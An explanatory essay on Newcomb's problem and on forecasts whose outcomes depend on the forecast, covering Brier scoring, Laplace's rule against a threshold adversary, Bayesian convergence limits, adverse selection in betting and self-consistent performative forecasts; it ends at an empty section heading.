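# Newcomb's Problem and Bets Whose Outcome Depends on the Guess

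## Two kinds of dependence on a guess

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. A predictor with an excellent record has guessed which of two options a person will take and has set the payoffs based on that guess. In a related group of problems, someone estimates the probability of an event, and the event then happens or doesn't because of that estimate. Both kinds of problem violate an assumption behind most statistics and most everyday betting, that guessing about the facts doesn't change them.

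A gambler's warning to his son in Damon Runyon's "The Idyll of Miss Sarah Brown" comes close to the second problem. The story is included in Runyon's *Stories à la Carte* (1954), and Quotewise, a quotation website, traces it to *Collier's Weekly* of January 28, 1933. It is about Masterson, a high-stakes bettor known as The Sky. When The Sky leaves home, his father has no money for him and offers advice instead. Some day, he says, a man will show The Sky a new deck of cards with the seal unbroken and offer to bet that the jack of spades will jump out and squirt cider in his ear. "Do not bet him", the father says, because anyone who does will get an ear full of cider.

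The man with the deck picked this bet out of all possible bets, so he presumably has some way of making the cider come out. A person who reasoned only from the decks they have handled would put the chance near zero and expect to win easily. The Sky later uses the same trick. A crap shooter gives him odds of 3 to 1 that he cannot throw a peanut from second base to home plate. The Sky puts up $200 against $600 and throws a peanut that he has loaded with lead. The crap shooter breaks even at those odds if one throw in four succeeds, so the bet would strongly favor him if the peanut were ordinary. His mistake was to treat the throw as a random peanut throw.

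We can informally call a bet of this kind a Runyon-style bet, though this is not an established term. In the story, the jack squirts cider only if the victim accepts the bet. The outcome doesn't depend on how likely he thought the cider was, and he can protect himself by declining. In a more troublesome case, the outcome depends on the probability he states. The man with the deck would first ask for the probability that the jack will squirt cider, then make the answer look bad by having the jack squirt if the number is low and not if it is high. Declining to bet doesn't help someone whose job is to state a probability, such as a forecaster at a weather office.

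### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised Newcomb's problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick first published it. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked the reader to imagine a being that has never, as far as the reader knows, wrongly predicted the reader's choices, and has often correctly predicted other people's choices in the situation the reader is about to face. One box holds $1,000. A second, closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The reader may take both boxes or only the closed one. The being put the million in the closed box if it predicted that the reader would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the reader would take both. The reader knows all of this and chooses after the being has finished.

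| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking only the closed box is that people who do so almost always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both almost always leave with $1,000. The case for taking both is that the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone.

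A judge of character who predicts slightly better than a coin toss would be enough to set the two arguments against each other, provided the person choosing values each extra dollar equally. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019), a handout for a course on paradoxes, sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%. If each payoff is weighted by its probability given the choice, the closed box alone is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the two boxes together are worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With accuracy *a*, the same calculation favours the closed box when *a* × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − *a*) × 1,000,000, which happens once *a* passes 0.5005. Many readers of *Scientific American* found this threshold for themselves after the magazine ran a column on the problem in July 1973.

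The two arguments also divide up the possibilities differently, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) shows by drawing the table twice. In one table the columns are the predictor's two possible predictions, as above, and taking both boxes pays more in each column. In the other the columns are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". Taking both boxes then pays more if the predictor is mistaken ($1,001,000 against nothing) but less if it is correct ($1,000 against $1,000,000). The two tables contain the same payoffs, so the choice of columns cannot settle the matter without a further reason to prefer one set.

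Newcomb himself would have taken only the closed box. Benford (2010), who had worked with him, reports his reason as "why fight a God-like being?" Nozick observed that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious but that they divide almost evenly over what it is. But of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 were for taking only the closed box, 37 were for taking both, and the rest were for cheating or for rejecting the set-up, according to Nozick's count, which Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974).

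### Who predicts, and when

In his commentary on those letters, Nozick also drew the distinction that separates Newcomb's problem from a Runyon-style bet. In decision theory, one option *dominates* another if it does better whatever the state of the world. Dominance usually settles a choice, but it fails when the choice affects the state of the world. Nozick argued that only this kind of connection should count against dominance. An act may be strong evidence about the state of the world without influencing it, and in Gardner's column he held that such evidence alone is not enough to set dominance aside.

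Suppose the timing of Newcomb's problem were changed so that the person with the million watches which boxes the chooser takes, and only then fills the closed box or leaves it empty. Taking both boxes would then yield $999,000 less than taking only the closed one. The argument that both boxes hold $1,000 more "in either event" no longer works, because the choice determines whether the closed box is filled. In the original problem, the closed box is already full or empty when the chooser decides. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, for example, a superintelligence called Omega sets down the boxes and flies off to its next game before the person chooses.

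A third arrangement combines features of both. An opponent predicts what probability the forecaster will state, fixes the outcome in advance to make that number look bad, and hides the result. The sealed deck in the father's warning fits this arrangement if one imagines that the man tampered with the cards before resealing them.

| Case | Order of events | Who predicts what | Effect of a last-minute change of mind |
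|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The predictor guesses the act and fills the box or leaves it empty; then the agent acts | The predictor predicts the agent's act | None on the contents of the box |
| Runyon-style bet on an estimate | The forecaster states a probability; then the opponent brings the event about or prevents it | The forecaster predicts the event; the opponent only reacts | The event can change with it |
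| Sealed outcome | The opponent guesses the coming estimate and fixes the outcome; then the forecaster states a probability | The opponent predicts the estimate, and the forecaster predicts the event | None on the outcome, though the opponent's guess may now be wrong |

The word "predictor" is confusing here because it could refer to either party. In Newcomb's problem, it refers to the being that guesses what the agent will do. In a Runyon-style bet, only the victim makes a prediction, and the opponent just has to hear it and act quickly. It is safer to reserve *predictor* for a party that guesses the agent's choice and to call the agent who states a probability a *forecaster*. A bet with a sealed outcome involves both a predictor and a forecaster.

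The difference affects whether a forecaster can gain by giving an unexpected number. Suppose an opponent expects the forecaster to put the chance of cider at 1%, and primes the jack in advance. A forecaster who says 99% instead will be almost exactly right. But an opponent who waits for the number will hear the 99% and leave the jack alone, so the surprise gains nothing. A written record of past rounds might look the same in both cases, with cider after the low numbers and none after the high ones. To tell the cases apart, one would have to learn when the opponent acts.

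Not everyone accepts that the timing affects what one should do. Robert Heppe, one of the readers whose letters Nozick discussed, held that Newcomb's problem is equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and in the open. Another, A. S. Gilbert, compared it to acting first while an observer tries to transmit the choice to a mind reader in the next room. If they are right, Newcomb's problem amounts to a Runyon-style bet, and taking only the closed box is the obvious choice. Nozick replied that anyone who offers a parallel case must also explain why one case seems clear and the other does not, and that the explanation must not itself be a reason for deciding them differently. He accepted that this requirement also applied to his own parallels, which favored taking both boxes.

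Other correspondents asked whether the being had made its prediction before or after they began thinking about the problem. If after, they would try hard to settle on taking only the closed box, so that the being's data would include this resolve. Their question is a good one because a single story can contain both kinds of dependence. A resolution formed before the prediction can help cause it, but the act of reaching for the boxes comes too late to do so.

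### Credence, forecast and ordinary data

The forecasting cases require a distinction between credence and forecast. A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Betting odds roughly measure it. If the crap shooter who risked $600 to win $200 was betting for profit, his credence that the peanut would reach the plate was below 1/4. A *forecast* is the probability that an agent announces. The two often agree, but they can differ. A weather presenter with a credence of 0.6 in rain may announce 0.8, because viewers mind getting wet without warning more than carrying an umbrella they do not need.

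In the textbook setting, the data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed). Suppose someone repeatedly draws a card from a standard 52-card deck, replacing it and shuffling before the next draw. Each draw has a 1/52 chance of giving the jack of spades, regardless of the earlier draws and of what onlookers have guessed. Textbook definitions of i.i.d. state only the first kind of independence, between draws, because everyone assumes that guesses don't affect a shuffled deck. Both kinds matter for forecasting. Someone who doesn't know the chance can learn it from the long-run frequency, then announce it without making the announcement false.

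Observations can depend on one another without depending on the forecast. Tomorrow's weather resembles today's, so a run of daily weather is not i.i.d., but a forecast of rain has no effect on whether it rains. Inference from such data is harder than inference from card draws, but statisticians have methods for it. When a forecast alters the event, more data about how the event behaved under past forecasts will not by itself show how it will behave under a new one.

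*Brier loss* scores a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower loss is better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain has a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

Squaring the distance has a useful consequence. Suppose a forecaster has credence *q* in rain and is deciding which number *p* to announce. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected loss is

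q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain *p*, so the announcement cannot change it. The term before it is smallest when *p* = *q*, that is, when the forecaster announces the credence they actually hold. If *q* = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for announcing 0.7, 0.25 for announcing 0.9, and 0.30 for announcing 1, or certainty of rain. A score based on plain distance would reward exaggeration, because the same forecaster's expected distance from the outcome is 0.42 after announcing 0.7 but only 0.30 after announcing 1.

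This argument for honesty requires *q* to stay fixed as *p* varies, but it does not require i.i.d. data. The presenter can try 0.7, 0.9 and 1 in the formula because the chance of rain is the same whichever forecast is given.

### When the chance depends on the forecast

If the forecast affects the event, we must replace the single number *q* with a *response function* f(p), the chance that the event happens if the forecast is *p*. For rain, f(p) is the same for every *p*. For a traffic jam, it probably falls as *p* rises, since some drivers who hear that a jam is likely will stay at home. As an invented example, f(p) could be 0.8 − 0.5p. The chance of a jam would then be 0.8 with a forecast of 0, but if the forecaster noticed this and announced 0.8 instead, the chance would fall to 0.4.

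Putting f(p) in place of *q* gives the expected Brier loss of a forecast that has an effect:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The forecaster could not affect the second term before, but now it depends on *p*. The term is small when the event is almost certain to happen or not to happen. A forecaster can therefore reduce the loss by knowing more, or by choosing a number that pushes the event toward certainty. Under Brier loss, the announcement with the best expected score is no longer guaranteed to be honest.

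The man with the cider corresponds to the harshest response function. A *threshold adversary* makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 1/2:

f(p) = 1 if p < 1/2, and f(p) = 0 if p ≥ 1/2.

Against the threshold adversary, the event happens if the forecast is 0.3 and does not happen if it is 0.7, and the loss is 0.49 either way. The best available forecast is 1/2, which loses exactly 0.25. A forecaster who knows the adversary's rule can work this out in advance but cannot improve on it. An honest forecast of 1/2 on a fair coin also loses 0.25 every time, but that loss comes from not knowing how the coin will land. With the adversary, anyone who knows the rule and has just announced 1/2 can be certain that the event will not happen.

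After announcing a forecast of 1/2, the forecaster has a credence of 0 in the event. The forecaster cannot make the two match by announcing 0 instead, because that forecast makes the event certain. No value of *p* satisfies f(p) = p, so no forecast remains correct after the adversary has heard it. The forecaster can still hold an accurate private credence, but could not if the adversary responded to the credence itself.

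When the outcome is sealed before the forecast, the definition of f(p) as "the chance that the event happens if the forecast is *p*" is ambiguous. It can mean the chance *given that* this is the forecast, or the chance that *would result* from stating it. Suppose an opponent guesses with 99% accuracy whether the forecast will be below 1/2, and primes the jack beforehand if he expects that it will. Over many rounds, cider follows 99% of the forecasts of 0.3, which suggests that f(0.3) is 0.99 on the first reading. But in any particular deck the jack is already either primed or not, and stating a different number won't change that, so f is flat on the second reading. The two readings agree if the opponent waits to hear the number, but not if he has guessed it in advance. Advocates of one box and of two boxes disagree about how to read the same "if".

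## The Bayesian view: dependence as one more hypothesis

A Bayesian starts with credences in rival hypotheses, together called the *prior*, and uses the rules of probability to revise them as evidence comes in. A Bayesian can handle outcomes that respond to forecasts without a new theory. "The outcome responds to what I announce" is one more hypothesis about the world, like "the coin is bent". The forecaster gives it some credence at the start, then raises or lowers that credence in light of the record.

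Suppose a traffic forecaster is unsure whether announcements affect traffic. On one hypothesis, the chance of a jam is 0.5 every day. On the other, it is 0.8 − 0.5p, the response function from the earlier example. The forecaster has equal credence in both and tests them by announcing 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. A jam on Monday is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely on the second hypothesis as on the first, and clear roads on Tuesday are 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely. If both happen, the odds move to 2.24 to 1 in favor of the second hypothesis, a credence of about 0.69. A month or two of such announcements would usually settle the question.

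A forecaster who had considered only the first hypothesis would never have found this out. So a Bayesian would say that someone who loses a Runyon-style bet left something out of their prior, as the crap shooter did by giving too little credence to the possibility of loaded peanuts.

Following the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk 2024) formally represents a Bayesian's beliefs about future observations as a single probability measure over sequences of them. The measure assigns a probability to every possible run, such as dry, dry, rain. Each forecast is the probability of the next outcome given the outcomes so far. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, every forecast can be computed from earlier outcomes, so an outcome that depends on the forecast depends on those earlier outcomes. A probability measure over sequences can represent any dependence of that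 kind.

### Exchangeability and Laplace's rule

Many ordinary priors rule out any dependence of the outcome on the guess, and people who hold them may not notice. Beliefs about a series of coin tosses are *exchangeable* if any two sequences with the same number of heads are equally probable, regardless of order. Three heads followed by three tails is then as probable as six tosses that alternate between heads and tails.

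De Finetti proved that exchangeable beliefs about an unending series of tosses match those of someone who thinks that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads and that the tosses are independent given that chance. Anyone who judges that order doesn't matter has therefore accepted the whole i.i.d. model, even if they have never thought about chances.

Laplace's rule is the best-known forecasting rule of this type. It results from spreading credence evenly over every possible chance from 0 to 1. If the event has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the forecast for the next trial is

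(k + 1)/(n + 2).

With no data the forecast is 1/2, and after nine occurrences in ten trials it is 10/12, or about 0.83. Other smooth priors give similar rules, and with i.i.d. data the starting point soon matters little. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates tosses of a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads, forecast by a skeptic who starts at 1/9 for heads and an optimist who starts at 8/9. After 600 tosses their forecasts differ by 7/609, or about 0.01.

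### Laplace's rule against the threshold adversary

Now let the threshold adversary, who makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, choose the outcomes instead.

| Round | Occurrences so far | Forecast | Outcome | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
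| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | 1 | 0.33 |

The pattern continues forever. In odd rounds the forecast is exactly 1/2 and the event doesn't happen. In even rounds the forecast is a little below 1/2 and the event does happen. The frequency of the event and the forecasts both tend to 1/2, so comparing only the two averages would reveal no problem. Yet no forecast is on the correct side of 1/2, and in every even round the loss from Laplace's rule is greater than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 1/2 would incur.

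The assumption that the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast failed first, and that made independence between rounds fail too. The adversary looks only at the current forecast, but the forecaster uses Laplace's rule to compute it from the earlier outcomes, so the past affects the next outcome. Laplace's rule gives the sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 the same probability, 1/140, but the adversary can produce only the first against this forecaster.

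By the sixth round, anyone watching would suspect that the outcomes alternate. Suppose the forecaster starts over with a prior that gives credence 0.1 to the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and 0.9 to the i.i.d. model behind Laplace's rule. The first forecast is now 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. That is below 1/2, so the adversary makes the event happen, which refutes the alternation hypothesis in the first round. The hypothesis fit the old sequence, but the new prior changed the first forecast and therefore the first outcome.

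### Why convergence does not rescue the forecaster

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about long-run Bayesian learning. Suppose one probability measure over a stream of data gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under a second measure. Then, as data accumulate, their forecasts for the entire future become arbitrarily close, with probability 1 according to the second. If the first measure is the forecaster's and the second is the true process, the forecaster's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

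A simple way to meet the condition is to divide the prior among a list of hypotheses and give each some positive weight, as in Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). The condition then holds for every hypothesis on the list, so convergence follows if the truth is on it. The list can be infinite, and can even include every process whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

It seems, then, that a forecaster with a rich enough prior should eventually learn to forecast the adversary. A short calculation shows why this can't happen. Write *p*ₜ for the forecast in round *t*. The adversary leaves two possibilities:

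- If *p*ₜ < 1/2, the event happens, and the forecaster gave this outcome probability *p*ₜ, which is less than 1/2.
- If *p*ₜ ≥ 1/2, the event does not happen, and the forecaster gave this outcome probability 1 − *p*ₜ, which is at most 1/2.

In both cases, the actual outcome had a probability of at most 1/2 on the forecaster's own forecast. The prior probability of the first *n* outcomes together is the product of these *n* probabilities, so it is at most

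(1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 2⁻ⁿ.

For the six rounds in the table the product is 1/140, which is below the limit of 2⁻⁶ = 1/64.

If the prior had given positive weight *w* to the infinite sequence that actually occurs, the first *n* outcomes would have a prior probability of at least *w* for every *n*. But that probability is at most 2⁻ⁿ, which eventually falls below any positive number. If *w* were one in a million, the contradiction would come by round 20, since 2⁻²⁰ is slightly less than a millionth. So the prior gave the sequence zero weight. This holds for every prior whose probabilities the forecaster announces, so the condition of the convergence theorem fails.

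Forecasts can converge even when the condition fails. QuantEcon gives the example of a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads. Someone who spreads credence smoothly over all possible chances gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply, but the forecasts still converge to 0.65 for other reasons. With the adversary, the forecasts cannot converge to the outcomes, because every forecast is at least 1/2 away from what happens. The 2⁻ⁿ calculation shows that changing the prior won't help.

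This makes it hard to treat dependence as just one more hypothesis. The hypothesis "the event happens exactly when my forecast is below 1/2" implies a definite sequence of outcomes only once the forecasting rule is fixed. A Bayesian who announces their credences gets that rule from the prior, which is supposed to include this hypothesis. Adding the adversary's sequence to the prior changes the forecasts, which changes the sequence, as happened with alternation.

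This forecaster also passes the usual Bayesian test of rationality. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss however the events turn out, and no one can construct one against forecasts that come from a single probability measure. Vovk distinguishes this internal coherence from agreement with reality, which fails when a bettor who risks very little makes a large gain at the forecaster's prices. Here a bettor who knows the adversary's rule can stake everything on the coming outcome and at least double the money in every round. Against Laplace's rule, $1 becomes $140 after six rounds.

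### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam requires that a universal forecasting method eventually pick up any pattern a computer could generate, and that a computer be able to carry out the method. He then proves that no method can meet both requirements. For any computable method, we can build a sequence by calculating the method's next forecast at each step and writing down an outcome to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never converges on it. Such arguments are called *diagonal* after proofs that construct an object to differ from each item on a list in at least one place.

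Someone with a copy of the forecasting method could calculate its forecasts in advance, write out as much of Putnam's sequence as they liked, and seal it in an envelope before the first forecast. The sequence therefore doesn't react to the forecasts as they are made. This is the sealed-outcome case from earlier, with a predictor who is never wrong because the forecaster's next number follows from a known rule.

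One response is to give up Putnam's second requirement. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of algorithmic probability, proposed a family of forecasting methods that includes a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses. That mixture converges on every computable pattern, but no computer can carry it out. Its defenders can reply that it is an ideal and that a computable approximation will do in practice. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this reply conflicts with their claim that the choice of prior hardly matters because forecasts converge in the end. Putnam's argument also applies to the approximation, which will therefore fail to converge on some computable sequences.

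Even the uncomputable ideal mixture would be safe only from an opponent who has to compute its forecasts in advance. A threshold adversary who hears each forecast would beat it too, because the 2⁻ⁿ calculation does not depend on computability. The sequence he produced would have to be uncomputable, since the mixture gives positive weight to every computable sequence.

### The grain of truth in games

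Most opponents are pursuing their own interests, not trying to make anyone's forecasts look bad, so a Bayesian might hope to learn how they play. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat a game forever. Each player holds beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses a best reply to them. With two players, beliefs contain what Kalai and Lehrer call a *grain of truth* if each player gives positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using. If so, both players eventually predict the play accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

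The repeated prisoner's dilemma is an example. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a version in which two Bayesian players, both with a grain of truth, either cooperate forever or, after some finite time, both defect forever.

Beliefs that meet the condition are hard to find. The best strategy for each of us depends on which strategies we think the other might use. For both of us to have a grain of truth, my list of your possible strategies must include the one that is optimal given your list of mine, and vice versa. John Nachbar (1997, 2005) and Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) proved that sets of strategies with this feature cannot also have certain other attractive properties.

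Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, attribute the strength of the assumption to the infinite horizon. In a game with finitely many rounds, the more general condition from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem only ensures that the players can update by Bayes' rule, but in an infinite game it also covers events that no one could observe in finite time. Similarly, when a forecaster faces the threshold adversary, Laplace's rule gives positive probability to every finite run of outcomes, including the adversary's first million, but zero probability to the adversary's whole infinite sequence.

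Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) present a general solution in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the optimal strategies for Bayesians with any reasonable prior over the set. They use a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that programs can consult about programs that consult the same device. The oracle gives one set of answers that stays consistent when everyone knows and uses it. No ordinary program can serve as this oracle, but they show that one can approximate it ever more closely, though with no way to tell how close it is.

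This largely answers the impossibility results for players who choose their moves without seeing each other's forecasts. It doesn't help against the threshold adversary, because no forecast satisfies f(p) = p in that case.

### Announcing one number and believing another

The calculation above assumed that the forecaster announces their credence. A Bayesian can instead keep a private credence that they form only after making the announcement.

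Suppose the forecaster announces numbers by Laplace's rule but privately starts with credence 0.01 that they face the threshold adversary and 0.99 that the outcomes are i.i.d. with an unknown chance. Given the announced numbers, the six outcomes in the table had probability 1 under the adversary hypothesis and 1/140 under the i.i.d. hypothesis. After six rounds, the odds in favor of the adversary are therefore 0.01 to 0.99/140, or 140 to 99, which gives a private credence of about 0.59. After ten rounds it is about 0.97. From then on, the forecaster can predict each outcome with near certainty as soon as they announce a number.

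In this set-up, dependence is just one more hypothesis. The public rule does not depend on the private credences, so the adversary's behavior determines a definite sequence, and the forecaster can give that sequence positive weight. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then applies to the private credences, though the announced forecasts are still as bad as before.

The method works if the forecaster can change their credence after the announcement without the adversary reacting. The forecaster can then act on the private credence, for instance by stepping out of the way of the cider. But this does little to help people who rely on the forecasts. A weather office couldn't fix the problem by publishing a correction, because the correction would be another forecast that the adversary could react to.

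### The offer of a bet as evidence

A Bayesian can treat the offer of a bet as evidence and ask how likely the other person would be to offer it if the bet were honest.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers for the sealed deck, that one stranger in 1,000 carries a rigged deck. Half of them would offer to bet that the jack will squirt cider, while only one in 100,000 people with an ordinary deck would. The offer is then 50,000 times as likely from a stranger with a rigged deck, so it raises the odds that the deck is rigged from 1:999 to about 50:1, a credence of 98%. This update is enough to support the father's advice without a special principle against betting with strangers.

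So someone who is offered a bet should either accept it or change their mind, at least if the stakes are small and betting costs nothing. Suppose I think a coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and a person who has seen it offers to pay me 9 to 1 if it landed tails. If I turn the bet down, I must have changed my mind about something. I might now think that heads is very likely, or that the person doesn't intend to pay. How I should update also depends on what the person wants. Someone who would rather mislead me than win my money could offer a bet that he expects me to refuse, so that I update in the wrong direction.

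The founders of subjective probability knew about this problem. Frank Ramsey, who proposed measuring beliefs by the odds a person will accept, warned that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter his state of opinion." Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, quotes this along with an example from the statistician John Hartigan. If you told a room full of meteorologists that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.95, and they all rushed to bet with you, you would presumably want to reconsider.

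Economists call the underlying problem *adverse selection*. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* illustrates it with George Akerlof's example of used cars. The dealer knows which cars are bad, and the buyer knows this. A buyer who fears paying a good price for a bad car may buy nothing, even though both sides would gain from the sale of a good one.

Morris works out how adverse selection changes the odds at which people will bet. In his model, two people consider a bet on whether a Republican will win an election. Each sees a private signal between 0 and 1, and high signals are more likely if the Republican is going to win. The bet takes place only if both accept it. Suppose the first person's prior credence in a Republican win is 3/4, the second's is 1/4, and the first can pay the second 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Republican wins.

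The second person agrees to sell only after a signal of 1/2 or less, which is evidence against the Republican. If the first person ignored this, they would buy on any signal of 1/4 or more. Taking it into account divides their odds by three, so they buy only if their own signal is at least 1/2. At a signal of exactly 1/2, which favors neither outcome, their credence from their own information alone is 3/4, yet they will pay no more than 50 cents for the ticket. They also won't sell such a ticket to this opponent at any price, because someone who started out so doubtful would buy only after seeing strong evidence for the Republican.

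So a Bayesian with precise credences can have a gap between the odds at which they will bet for an event and the odds at which they will bet against it. If the two people had started with the same prior, they would not have bet at any odds. The gap is orderly only when the signals vary smoothly. In another of Morris's examples, with only two possible signals, a person who has seen a bad one will buy the $1 ticket at a price between 2/3 and 5/7 of a dollar, refuse it between 5/9 and 2/3, and buy it again below 5/9. When the price falls below 2/3, an opponent who has seen good news stops selling, so an offer to sell becomes worse news, and the lower price isn't enough to make up for it.

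Morris uses this model to challenge a common explanation of why people avoid bets with unknown probabilities, which is that they dislike not knowing the probability in itself. He replies that an unknown probability usually means someone else may know more, plausibly the other party to the bet. This reply works less well for Daniel Ellsberg's two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn even when they can choose either color, and the offer therefore tells them nothing about the mix. Morris suggests that they are following a rule that is sensible for suspicious bets but doesn't fit this one.

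Wheeler allows a gap between buying and selling prices even when there is no opponent. He would pay up to €10 for a ticket worth €100 if Germany wins the next soccer World Cup, and would sell one for no less than €90. Between those prices he would neither buy nor sell, and he doesn't claim to have one exact credence that explains both prices.

Either sort of gap can protect a bettor, but against the threshold adversary the gap must be extreme. An opponent who trades first and decides the outcome afterward can make any $1 ticket the bettor buys worthless and any ticket the bettor sells pay out the full dollar. The bettor is safe only when buying at $0 and selling at $1, which amounts to refusing to bet.

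## Forecasts that stay true once announced

A forecaster who must publish a number and knows that people will react to it can look for one that will still be correct after they do. This *self-consistent forecast* is a number *p* for which f(p) = p, or a fixed point of *f*.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because a forecast published with enough authority changes what people do, and so changes the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount his reasoning in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on forecasts that affect what they forecast.

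Two replies appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. They asked when a public prediction of a price could come true despite its effects. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts. Voters who learn who is ahead may move toward the leader (a *bandwagon effect*) or toward the candidate who is behind (an *underdog effect*). In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness, and note that researchers disagree about how strong the two effects are.

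Suppose that a candidate would get 60% of the vote if no one published a forecast, and that a bandwagon effect adds 2 points to the actual share for every 10 points the announced share is above 50%. Announcing 60% then produces 62%, so the forecast is too low. Announcing 62% produces 62.4%, which is closer, and announcing 62.5% produces exactly 62.5%. With an underdog effect of the same size, announcing 60% produces 58%, and the forecast that matches its own result is about 58.3%. The same reasoning applies to probabilities, which, like vote shares, lie between 0 and 1.

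### Why a continuous response has a self-consistent forecast

The response function can be plotted in a square, with the forecast from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting chance from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. The curve starts on the left side of the square, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right side, which is on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent.

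In symbols, *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* = 0 and at most 0 when *p* = 1. If *f* is continuous, the difference must equal 0 for some *p* from 0 to 1. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several quantities at once.

For the threshold adversary, the graph runs along the top of the square until the forecast reaches 1/2, then jumps to the bottom. The diagonal, where the forecast equals the resulting probability, passes through the gap, so no forecast is self-consistent.

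The adversary can maintain that gap only if he hears each forecast exactly. If he mishears each one by a small random amount, as often too high as too low, the chance of the event falls steeply but continuously as the forecast passes 1/2, and it equals 1/2 when the forecast is 1/2. A forecaster who announces 1/2 is now right, though the expected Brier loss is still 0.25.

Votes come in whole numbers, so the response to an election forecast moves in steps. If a million voters would each change their minds at a slightly different forecast, each step is about a millionth of the vote and the remaining error is negligible. Large steps cause more trouble, and they can arise even when people mean well. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counselors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below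 a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student has a 0.8 chance of graduating with help and 0.6 without it, and that the school helps anyone with a forecast below 0.7. Any forecast below 0.7 makes the chance 0.8, and any other forecast makes it 0.6, so no forecast is self-consistent, just as with the adversary.

Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that this requires knowing the whole response function, including how much people will believe the forecast. If the bandwagon effect in the election example were half as strong because fewer voters trusted the pollster, the self-consistent forecast would be 61.1% instead of 62.5%.

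In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each error. Some do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. If there are enough of these people, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even when the forecaster does not know how far people will believe it. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even for an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

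### When a false forecast scores better

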